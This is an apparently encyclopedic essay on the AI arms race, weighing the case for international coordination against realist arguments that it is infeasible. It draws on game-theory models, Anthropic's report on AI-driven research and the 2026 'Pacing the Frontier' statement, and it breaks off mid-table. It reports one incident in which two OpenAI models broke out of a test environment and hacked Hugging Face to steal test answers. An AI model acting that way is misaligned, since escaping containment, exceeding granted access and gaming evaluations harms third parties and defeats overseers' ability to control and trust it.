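# AI Arms Races and Global Coordination: The Case for Agreement and the Case That It Is Infeasible

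## The AI race and what global coordination could mean

An AI arms race is a competition among states, and among the companies under their jurisdiction, to build the most capable artificial intelligence first. Some people argue that developers who put safety first are at a disadvantage in such a race, so only coordination among all the main developers can limit the danger. Others argue that such coordination is infeasible because great powers will not let anyone else decide matters their security depends on.

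The main danger at issue is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. This danger is greatest with superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all domains. *A Race to Extinction*, a 2023 article in Harvard International Review, was an early account of how competition makes the danger worse. The faster AI advances, the less time researchers have to learn how to keep it in line with human interests, and fear of losing pushes companies and governments to cut corners. The article's other main point, that merely believing a race is on may be enough to make people behave recklessly, has aged better than its estimate of who was ahead, which is long out of date.

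### Who is racing

The race is multipolar, meaning that several independent states take part with no authority above them. At the end of 2026, three American companies lead: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) lists other American firms with their own models, including xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. China has dozens of developers. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are the best known abroad, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and many others also maintain model families. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model in June 2026 trained entirely on Chinese chips.

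China is a major producer of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a Chinese model for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released in June. It was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

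That is a lag of six months, which is consistent with earlier gaps. The research group Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap always between four and 14 months. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 the best open-weight models from any country are about four months behind the best closed ones.

Model rankings swing much more than this. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the leading American models at one kind of coding test, and Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). By December K3's successor ranked twelfth on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 47 points against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Part of the fall came from changes to the index, which the firm had rebuilt in late October. The same Kimi model ranked fourth on the old version. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？*,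 a Chinese commentary on the ranking, 祁 (2026) nonetheless thinks the new index is fairer because it gives more weight to long and difficult work. If so, an estimate of half a year may now understate the American lead.

Other states run smaller programmes. South Korea is putting 9.4 trillion won into its bid to become one of the top three AI powers, as 김 reported in *[AI는 지금] AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국…경쟁국 전략은* (2026). 김's *인도도 독자 AI 키운다…세계 각국 기술 자립 속도전* (2026) reports that governments in Japan, India, Europe and the Middle East are also funding their own models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) judges that none of these countries can match the United States or China alone, though together they might keep some freedom of choice.

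### States and the firms that do the work

Private firms build most AI and have their own motives, though arguments about the race tend to treat each state as a "sovereign developer", a single actor that builds AI and answers to nobody. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for customers, and Chinese companies compete with each other just as hard, according to Gul. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

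The Chinese state is closer to its firms than this might suggest. In a November report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) called the spread of open-weight models a deliberate strategy by Beijing, backed by state policy and capital. The committee was arguing against those models, so its interpretation of Beijing's intentions deserves more caution than its claim about state capital.

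"Sovereign" fits best when the question is who can make and keep an agreement. Only a state can sign a treaty, pass a law that binds every company on its territory, or send inspectors into a data centre. The word fits badly as a description of why the race happens, since two governments could both want to slow down and still have to restrain companies that would lose money by it. It also stops fitting once a developer has published a model's parameters, because no government can recall them. (Sellers use "sovereign AI" differently. Companies such as France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere offer it to governments that want to depend less on American and Chinese suppliers, as 장 described in *[유미's 픽] 미·중 AI 패권 틈새 노린 코히어·미스트랄AI…소버린 AI 경쟁 본격화* (2026).)

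### From a hotline to a world authority

Global coordination means any arrangement in which the main AI powers limit development together. Some forms require far more of a state than others.

An incident hotline is the least demanding form of coordination. It lets one government tell another that something has gone wrong, or ask whether an attack was an accident, but it sets no limits on either. The United States and China agreed to set one up in September 2026, though Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify a call. A hotline is also useful only if the other side answers. Beijing left American calls unanswered after the bombing of its Belgrade embassy in 1999 and again after an air collision near Hainan in 2001, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*,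 and the two countries' defence telephone link requires 48 hours' notice. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would therefore add a standing dialogue with regular meetings and a narrow agenda, modelled on the two militaries' existing talks about encounters at sea.

Shared standards go further. Governments agree on measures such as common safety tests or accident-reporting rules, but each applies them at home and can stop at any time. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a tougher version, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce ways of telling military AI from civilian AI, such as watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since governments would pay more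 for compliant systems and could shut out other sellers.

Under reciprocal limits between two powers, a state for the first time gives up capability it could have had, on condition that the other does the same. The two might agree on pacing, which is deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, or on a moratorium, which is a halt to a defined kind of development, such as training runs above a certain size. Each could monitor the other with its own intelligence services. Given who is racing, an agreement between the two would at first cover nearly all frontier AI development, but it would cover less each year if they stood still while others caught up.

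A multilateral treaty with inspections deals with that problem by including the others. But foreign inspectors would need access to data centres, and perhaps to records of what ran in them, which governments and companies now keep secret.

The strongest form of coordination is a global body with binding authority. A state that signs a treaty knows its obligations in advance and can usually withdraw, whereas a state under a global body must accept future decisions, including ones it votes against. No great power is subject to such a body today on any question of security. The UN Security Council can bind other countries, but each of its five permanent members holds a veto.

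Much of the disagreement over coordination arises because people have different forms of it in mind. The case that coordination is necessary can usually rest on reciprocal limits or a treaty with inspections, while the case that it is infeasible usually targets a global authority, where that case is strongest. Both can be right. Washington and Beijing might never obey a world AI authority but still cap their largest training runs and spy on each other to verify compliance. Agreement on a modest measure is also weak evidence that governments would accept a more demanding one. Two governments that set up a hotline, for example, might still refuse to admit inspectors.

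### Two games

Whether limits can last depends heavily on what each state wants most. Game theory offers two simple models in which states A and B each choose between restraint and racing without knowing what the other will do. Each state ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's number listed first.

In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does:

| | B restrains | B races |
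|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by showing restraint and 2 by racing. A therefore races, B does too for the same reason, and each gets 2 when both could have had 3. A state that pursues unilateral safety, which means slowing down or spending on safety without assurance that rivals will do the same, gets the worst payoff, 1, if its rival races. Trust doesn't solve the problem either, because a state certain of its rival's restraint would still gain by racing.

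The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Its table swaps the two highest numbers:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each state now does best to restrain if it expects the other to restrain, but still does best to race if it expects the other to race. If the numbers measure how much a state values each result, and A thinks B will restrain with probability *p*, then restraint is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) to A and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is worth more when *p* is greater than one half. A state that seriously doubts its rival's restraint will therefore race, even though it would much prefer that both restrain.

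Which outcome a government ranks first depends on what it expects to happen to the winner. It will prefer to race while its rivals hold back if it expects the winner to safely dominate them, but it will prefer joint restraint if it expects the winner to lose control of the AI it has built.

### Cheating, fear and rank

Verification, or checking that the other parties are keeping an agreement, can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If B would spot A's cheating and immediately start racing, A would have an advantage only briefly. Its payoff from cheating would drop from 4 to close to 2, which is worse than the 3 it gets from joint restraint.

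An agreement to limit AI works only if each party can detect violations in time to respond. People fear breakout, in which one party leaves the agreement or secretly breaks it, and gains a decisive strategic advantage before others can react. Such an advantage would be large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic about verifying limits on AI itself. They argue that civilian and military systems are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to pry into a state's military and economic secrets.

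The same likeness contributes to the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke them to respond. A race can therefore start even if nobody wants one. In the late 1950s, American policymakers feared that the Soviet Union had overtaken them in nuclear missiles, so they built more missiles to catch up. The United States had been ahead all along, according to Harvard International Review. A similar mistake about AI could have worse consequences than overspending. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so fear of a rival's coming breakthrough could prompt a preventive attack even if the breakthrough was never possible.

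Relative gains are what a state gains compared with its rivals. Beijing might object to a freeze on new AI models because it would lock in an American lead, while Washington might object because it would give Chinese firms time to catch up secretly. Both countries could be safer with the freeze, and both could still refuse it because each thought the other would gain more. Realist scholars of international relations, who explain state behaviour as a search for security in a world without a higher authority, expect governments to think this way.

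### Three meanings of "infeasible"

Some people who call coordination infeasible mean that governments could not keep an agreement even if they sincerely wanted one, perhaps because no instrument can tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one. Better instruments would answer this technical objection, and so would an agreement about something easier to observe. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the editors praise the cartel proposal for moving the problem "from the technically intractable to the politically challenging".

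Others mean that an agreement is politically impossible now. The tools might exist, but the present leaders would not sign, or their legislatures would not ratify. This is a claim about particular people and circumstances, so it can stop being true after an election or a summit.

The boldest claim is that coordination would stay impossible even after an AI disaster that killed many people. On this view, the disaster would frighten governments without making them trust each other, and it might drive them to race harder. Realist theory supports this claim because it attributes distrust between governments to the lack of a higher authority, which a disaster would not create. The claim is also the hardest to test in advance, because only such a disaster would provide direct evidence.

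Whether coordination is infeasible depends as much on what "infeasible" means as on the level of coordination proposed. Hardly anyone expects the great powers to submit to a global body on AI this year, so saying that it is politically impossible now settles very little. The claim that two frightened governments could not hold to a cap on training runs, even after an accident and with every tool that engineers could give them, is much stronger and needs a different kind of evidence.

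## The case that racing makes global coordination necessary

The case for coordination does not depend on anyone being reckless. Its supporters think that sensible developers, each looking after its own interests, will together take more risk than any of them wants. The argument has six steps:

1. Safety work costs time. A developer that tests a model for another three months could have spent those months, and the same people and chips, on making it more capable.
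2. The lead is valuable. Whoever builds the most capable AI first gains money, military power or both, possibly at the expense of whoever comes second.
3. The harm of an accident falls on everyone. If people lose control of a superintelligent system, it hardly matters which country built it.
4. Each developer therefore spends too little on safety. It takes the whole benefit of moving faster, while most of the extra danger lands on other people.
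5. No single developer can repair this alone. One that slows down gives up its place, and its rivals go on taking the same risks.
6. An agreement therefore has to bind all the main developers at once.

Any of these steps could fail. If safety work takes little time, a careful developer need not fall far behind. The value of the lead gives rivals a reason to race, while the shared harm of an accident gives them a reason to slow down, so a great deal depends on whether they would still race once they saw the danger. The claim that nobody can fix the problem alone must be tested against strategies that need no global authority. The conclusion is useful in practice only if states could detect cheating in time, and if great powers have accepted comparable limits before or would accept them now. Even a sound argument would show only that the risk stays high without an agreement, not that anyone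 can get one.

The argument for coordination centers on an externality, which is a cost that falls on outsiders. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes one in the ordinary business use of AI. Cheaper computing keeps lowering the cost of having AI do a task, but checking the work takes human time, which doesn't get cheaper at the same rate. Firms therefore have an incentive to use unchecked systems, because they keep the profits while the risk is spread over everyone else. The paper suggests several remedies, including liability rules that would make firms pay for rare disasters. A government can impose such rules on its own companies, but nobody can impose them on governments, so proponents of coordination conclude that preventing an arms race requires an agreement between states.

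### A model of the race

The best-known mathematical version is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The paper models *n* teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

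The winner then switches on its AI, which works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values a disaster at 0, its own success at 1, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The range of capabilities, µ, measures how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds at most one point to a team's score. One point seldom changes which team wins if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but it often does if they range from 0 to 1.

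Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own. All of them then face the same choice, so they settle on the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. To find that *s*, consider a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. The team gains ε*se*/µ.
- In the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, by ε. The team loses ε/*n*.

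If the gain is larger, every team cuts its safety further. If the loss is larger, every team adds some back. They stop where the two are equal, at *se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = µ/(*ne*). Safety cannot exceed 1, so the full result is *s* = min(1, µ/(*ne*)), the same as in the paper. Some values show how it behaves:

| Teams (*n*) | Range (µ) | Enmity (*e*) | Safety (*s*) | Chance of disaster |
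|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team starts with a lower chance of winning, so it has less to lose by taking risks. Halving the enmity between two teams eliminates the danger.

The two-team race with µ and *e* both at 1 also shows why a promise would not be enough. If both teams took full precautions, each would still win half the time and expect a payoff of 0.5. At the equilibrium they expect only 0.25, so both would be glad to sign a binding agreement. Without one, a team whose rival takes every precaution does best to cut its own safety to about 0.82, which raises its chance of winning from one half to two thirds and its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.54. The rival then has reason to cut too, and the cuts continue until both safety levels reach 0.5.

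Now suppose one of them returns to full safety on its own. Its chance of winning falls from 50% to 12.5%, but the chance of a disaster falls only from 50% to about 44%, because the careless team now wins most of the time. Unilateral safety is least attractive in cases like this, where a team gives up most of its chance of winning for a small reduction in risk.

Armstrong and colleagues draw fairly mild conclusions. They suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, merging teams, and agreeing to move away from the equilibrium when it is especially dangerous. They also suggest steering research towards methods where taking risks brings little advantage.

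The model cannot show that safety work slows a developer down, because that is one of its assumptions. Some people who favour coordination doubt that it is always true. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) that the leading companies underinvest in safety even by selfish standards, and that investing more would help them sell their products. If he is right, part of the shortfall has nothing to do with the race, and a company could fix that part immediately.

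### When knowing more raises the risk

The strangest result in the paper concerns information. For two teams, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know their own capabilities, because a team that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak has no special reason to gamble. Once teams know their own capabilities, the weak ones have a reason to gamble, since they are unlikely to win any other way. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. The leader's safety level is then its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so two strong teams that are level take enormous risks, while a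 team that is far ahead takes none.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that openness is harmful only in some races. In the older model, the highest score always wins. They added luck, so in their two-state version a state with score *k*₁ beats one with score *k*₂ with probability exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)). Here *m* is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how reliably a small lead turns into victory. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time when *m* is 1, 73% when it is 10, and more than 99% when it is 50.

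More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because skipping precautions is more likely to win the race. Openness can lower the risk if states discover that they are far apart and compete less, or raise it if they discover that they are close and both drop their precautions. The increase in risk outweighs the reduction only when small leads decide the race. In the main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge becomes riskier than private knowledge once *m*, the decisiveness of the race, passes about 6. Complete ignorance is still never riskier than private knowledge.

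Emery-Xu and colleagues match these cases with historical examples. Secrecy did harm in the missile race of the late 1950s. The United States had thought it was behind, but by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Openness did harm when the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the Americans, who were close behind, hurried their own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa, meanwhile, secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race. These examples illustrate the theory but hardly test it, since others might have fit less well.

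The AI race is close, and a good deal of information about it is public. The best American and Chinese models are months apart, and anyone can look up how the leading models score. Whether this makes the race more dangerous depends on whether a lead of a few months would be decisive. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away, and warned that hype about language models might itself raise the risk. That forecast now looks much less plausible, but their worry about hype still holds, because a government that expects a sudden, decisive breakthrough has more reason to cut corners, whether or not the breakthrough comes.

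They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's precautions count as well, each state benefits less from its own caution, and both invest less in it. This seems closer to how AI development works, because a developer can have an accident without winning the race. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. One of them was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

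In the model, a state that would take strong precautions against a rival as worried about disasters as itself also takes weaker ones against a less worried rival. So it matters which states an agreement leaves out. It also matters what the agreement covers, because two close rivals that only told each other how capable their systems were might race harder as a result.

### How people make the argument in 2026

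Most people who now call for coordination argue without equations. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn the United States that racing to superintelligence could lead to three kinds of disaster: a rival could win, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of the superintelligence they had built.

The possibility of losing the race is a weak reason for restraint by itself. At most one country can win, and it might not be the United States, but a government that is ahead could just as well treat that risk as a reason to speed up.

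The risk of war is a better reason to coordinate. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to push militaries to use AI in command, perhaps even in decisions about launching nuclear weapons, which would leave people less time to think in a crisis. AI capability is also much harder to measure than the number of planes or missiles, so two governments could look at the same systems, disagree about who was stronger, and both enter a confrontation expecting to win. A state that saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself might also attack before the rival's lead became permanent. Rendall and colleagues worry more about a war over Taiwan than one over data centres. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and the United States and China might already fight over it. They think neither country would start a war over data centres today, because both have nuclear weapons and most policymakers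 still regard superintelligence as science fiction.

Unlike past arms races, an AI race carries the danger of losing control of the technology. A race takes people and money away from work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, and makes governments secretive about that work. It also leaves many developers to judge separately whether a step is safe, so the least cautious of them decides for everyone, a problem Rendall and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, the chance that at least one would do so is about 40%. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects aiming at human-level general AI across 37 countries.

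Their proposed remedies are modest given their diagnosis. They doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence yet, and don't want to provoke it into starting. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so an agreement among today's main developers might only delay its development. They have more hope for safety research, including research that one country does alone. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligent system, so a state that finds a way to align AI has a reason to share the method. During the Cold War, the United States similarly shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

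Sharing a safety method freely is an exception to the claim that no single developer can repair anything alone, but a limited one. A rival might accept the method and still not take the time to apply it, particularly if applying it meant a slower or weaker model. In the Oxford model, sharing knowledge would help by reducing what developers must sacrifice for each level of safety, but the pressure to skimp on safety would remain.

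### A call from inside the race

In June 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer, made the argument about itself. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, is mostly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and trains its own successors. The company says this has not happened yet and might never. But its AI, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025.

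Anthropic also measures how well Claude does research by regularly asking new models to speed up a program that trains a small AI. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. In a longer experiment, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents study whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do in a week of work. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

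If the trend continues, the argument becomes stronger, because AI that speeds up AI research could turn a small lead into a large one. A lead would then be more valuable, and each month of caution would sacrifice more progress. Anthropic concluded that slowing down would probably be good if there were an effective way to do it. However, a meaningful pause would require several well-funded labs near the frontier, "in multiple countries", to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, agrees with the warning but points out that the word "China" never appears in Anthropic's analysis. This is a large omission, because the plan fails unless Chinese developers join it.

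Seven weeks later, on July 28, employees of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic's competitors, published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that there is a real risk of progress outrunning people's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Their only request is that the US government back an international effort to build "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

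The signatories want the means to slow down later, not a slowdown now, which let people sign who disagree about much else. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he would still prefer a planned slowdown to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed without knowing what form the tools should take, and hopes they will not become excessive. His colleague Leo Gao went much further and said people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, thinks the United States and China would be enough to start with, which would mean reciprocal limits between two powers rather than a world authority.

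The list had 1,134 names on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, in a copy that akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved. By August 2 it had grown to 1,324, as Willison (2026) noted. The signatories include:

- Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and several of its other founders
- Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI
- Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of AI at Meta
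- Anca Dragan, head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind
- Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence

OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. An early count that Mowshowitz reprinted had 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or roughly 10%, 3% and 2% of their staff as listed on LinkedIn. Elon Musk's xAI was notably absent. The signatures show that many senior people in the race believe the argument, but not what most of their colleagues think. The three companies with the most signatures are also all American.

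Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has drafted its own international agreement, called the statement progress but objected to its soft wording. He would have replaced the option to "buy time" with an option to stop before automated research got out of control. Mowshowitz sympathised, but thought the word "stop" would have lost too many signatures.

### The suspicion that leaders want to slow their rivals

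Companies that are ahead have an interest in slowing everyone else. A freeze would keep them ahead, and complicated rules are easier for a large firm to follow than for a small one. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion and was preparing to sell shares to the public when it called for a pause mechanism. Scientific American described sceptics who see such warnings as a business strategy to involve regulators in frontier AI while the company keeps racing to develop it. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, complained that the big companies were all joining a "hype train".

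Anthropic's other requests add to the suspicion. Around the time of the July statement, Amodei was also calling for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of another developer's model. A crackdown would presumably hurt smaller and foreign competitors most. Willison reports Anthropic's reply that it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

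The companies reply that they are asking for rules that would bind them too. Nolan reports that they want neutral, government-backed guidance that holds every company to the same rules at the same time and verifies that a slowdown is happening. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, together with other labs and open-source developers. Jason Wolfe, who works there, wrote that democratic processes, not individual companies, should set the pace of progress.

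This argument has some merit. A limit on the most capable models would stop the leaders first and let everyone below the limit catch up, which is an odd thing for a leader to want if profit is its only motive. It would also put a great deal of money at risk, since about 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

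The argument predates OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which existed when Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published their model. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI laws said that the labs' race had made protecting the public more urgent, and called the recent misbehaviour of AI agents a warning shot.

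The suspicion is more plausible when applied to who writes the rules. A limit on new models alone would protect whoever already had the best one, and so would a licence that only a large company could afford. The companies also know far more about the technology than the officials who would regulate them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped to shape the wording of the July statement. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, who signed the statement, would prefer the labs to design the pacing mechanisms themselves before the government steps in.

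## The case that great powers will not accept global control

Governments suspect each other's proposals to limit AI because whoever proposes a limit probably expects to benefit from it. Realists think this suspicion will last as long as there are independent states. Even realists who accept that the AI race is dangerous, and that only an agreement would make it safe, can still expect governments not to reach one.

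Kenneth Waltz, one of the most influential realists of the twentieth century, held that needing to solve a global problem does not make a solution possible, even if a strong sense of doom makes it obvious what needs doing. *The Balance of Global Public and Private Power* recounts that he had in mind pollution, poverty, population growth and the spread of weapons. Unlike a country, the world has no government that can act for the whole, so each state decides for itself whether and how to respond.

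### Self-help

Waltz (1979), in *Theory of International Politics*, starts from anarchy, which to realists means only that no authority stands above states. A citizen who feels threatened can call the police, but a state must look after its own security, a condition Waltz calls self-help. Self-help makes states wary of cooperation because they worry that a partner will gain more than they do. They also worry about coming to depend on others, so they will give up some wealth to stay independent.

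A government that depends on another country's AI can lose access to it. Goldstein reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models and did not explain the security concerns behind the order. A realist would advise any government that relied on those models to build its own, even if the result was worse. Under a global body, a state would depend on outsiders for far more than access to a tool, because it would be trusting them to make sure that no rival was secretly getting ahead.

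According to Waltz, nuclear weapons changed how some states protect themselves, but even these weapons did not end self-help, the need for each state to provide its own security. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority, failed. Anyone who expects superintelligence to bring about a world authority has to explain why fear of it would achieve more than fear of nuclear war did.

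Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, derives the realist view from five assumptions, all of which seem to fit AI:

1. **No authority stands above states.** Nobody can force a great power to stop training a model.
2. **Every state has some power to hurt others.** A commercial AI model can double as a weapon. Anthropic held back its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, and Goldstein reports that it could find more than ten thousand software vulnerabilities.
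3. **No state can be certain what another intends.** With AI, states are also unsure what others can do. Satellite images help analysts estimate the size of a data centre, but not which algorithms run inside it, as *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out.
4. **States want above all to survive.** A rival with superintelligence might be able to end their independence.
5. **States think strategically, but with poor information.** Rivals have reasons to hide or exaggerate how good their AI is.

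Mearsheimer argues that these assumptions together lead states to fear each other, rely on themselves and seek as much power over their rivals as they can get, even though none of the assumptions makes states aggressive by nature.

Other realists, including Waltz, think states mainly want to preserve the existing balance of power rather than dominate. This disagreement matters for AI because a state that wants to dominate has to win the race, whereas one that wants to avoid being dominated could accept a tie, which is roughly what a cap on both sides offers.

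### Who gains more

Even a treaty that nobody could break might fail. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, criticised scholars who accepted that states live under anarchy but thought cheating was the main thing preventing cooperation. He argued that they had overlooked relative gains. In his formula, a state values a deal at

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

where *V* is its own gain, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* measures how much it minds the gap. Suppose a cap on AI training is worth 3 to the United States and 5 to China, because it gives Chinese developers time to catch up. If *k* is 0, Washington values the deal at 3. If *k* is 2, it values the deal at −1 and refuses it, although the cap would have left it better off than no deal.

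Grieco expected *k*, a state's sensitivity to gaps between its own gains and its partner's, to be larger between adversaries than between allies, and larger for security than for trade. By that reasoning, it should be very large for AI. A country can use better AI to grow its economy, launch cyberattacks, design weapons and build still better AI, so a small gap this year could become a big one next year.

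Robert Powell, another political scientist, showed in 1991 that this concern depends on how much war would harm the states that fight it. In his model, a state minds a partner's larger gain because the partner might use it in an attack. If the harm is small enough that fighting is a real option, cooperation breaks down. If it is so great that neither side would start a war, the difference in gains matters much less, and the two can cooperate even with no authority above them.

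The United States and China can each destroy the other with nuclear weapons, and James Fearon, in his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks AI could not change that. An attacker would need to destroy nearly all its rival's nuclear weapons at once, or build a nearly perfect defence, without being able to test either under real conditions. The rival could respond with decoys, unpredictable movements, systems cut off from any network, and other ways of delivering a bomb. If Fearon is right, even a huge lead in AI would not let one country safely invade the other. Both would then have less reason to care about small differences in what they gain, though his argument will reassure governments only if they believe it.

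Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, cite another finding, by Duncan Snidal, that relative gains rarely prevent cooperation when the joint benefit is large or when more than two states are involved. With many states, a country that refuses a profitable deal with one rival falls behind the others that accept. This finding doesn't apply well to AI, because only two countries are near the frontier, and relative gains matter most between two states. Unlike a trade deal, an agreement to slow down also lets outsiders catch up with the states that sign it, so adding more competitors should make restraint harder.

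### Promises between unequal powers

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, describes a deeper problem, because it could arise even between governments that understood each other's motives perfectly. War is destructive, so there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. He gives two main reasons why governments may fail to reach one.

One obstacle to agreement is that states have private information about their own strength and reasons to lie about it. In 1904 Japan's military leaders thought they had an even chance of beating Russia if they attacked at once, while the Russians thought Japan would not dare. Japan would have gained by convincing Russia of its chances, but explaining how it planned to win might have ruined the plan. An AI developer could face the same difficulty, since the most convincing proof of what its system can do might show rivals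 how to build one.

The other reason is that a state which is growing stronger cannot promise to behave later as it does now. In Fearon's model, states A and B divide something worth 1 each year. If they fight, the winner takes all of it from then on. A's chance of winning a war is *p*₁ this year and will be *p*₂ from next year onwards. Once A is stronger, it will demand as much as B would give up to avoid a war. B can foresee this, so it attacks now if

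δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *C*(1 − δ)²

where *C* is what a war would cost B, and δ is how much B values something next year compared with the same thing this year. Suppose δ is 0.9, *C* is 1, and the two are evenly matched today. The table assumes that A tries to keep the peace by giving B everything in the first year:

| A's chance of winning next year | B's share in each later year | B's total if it accepts | B's total if it attacks now |
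|---|---|---|---|
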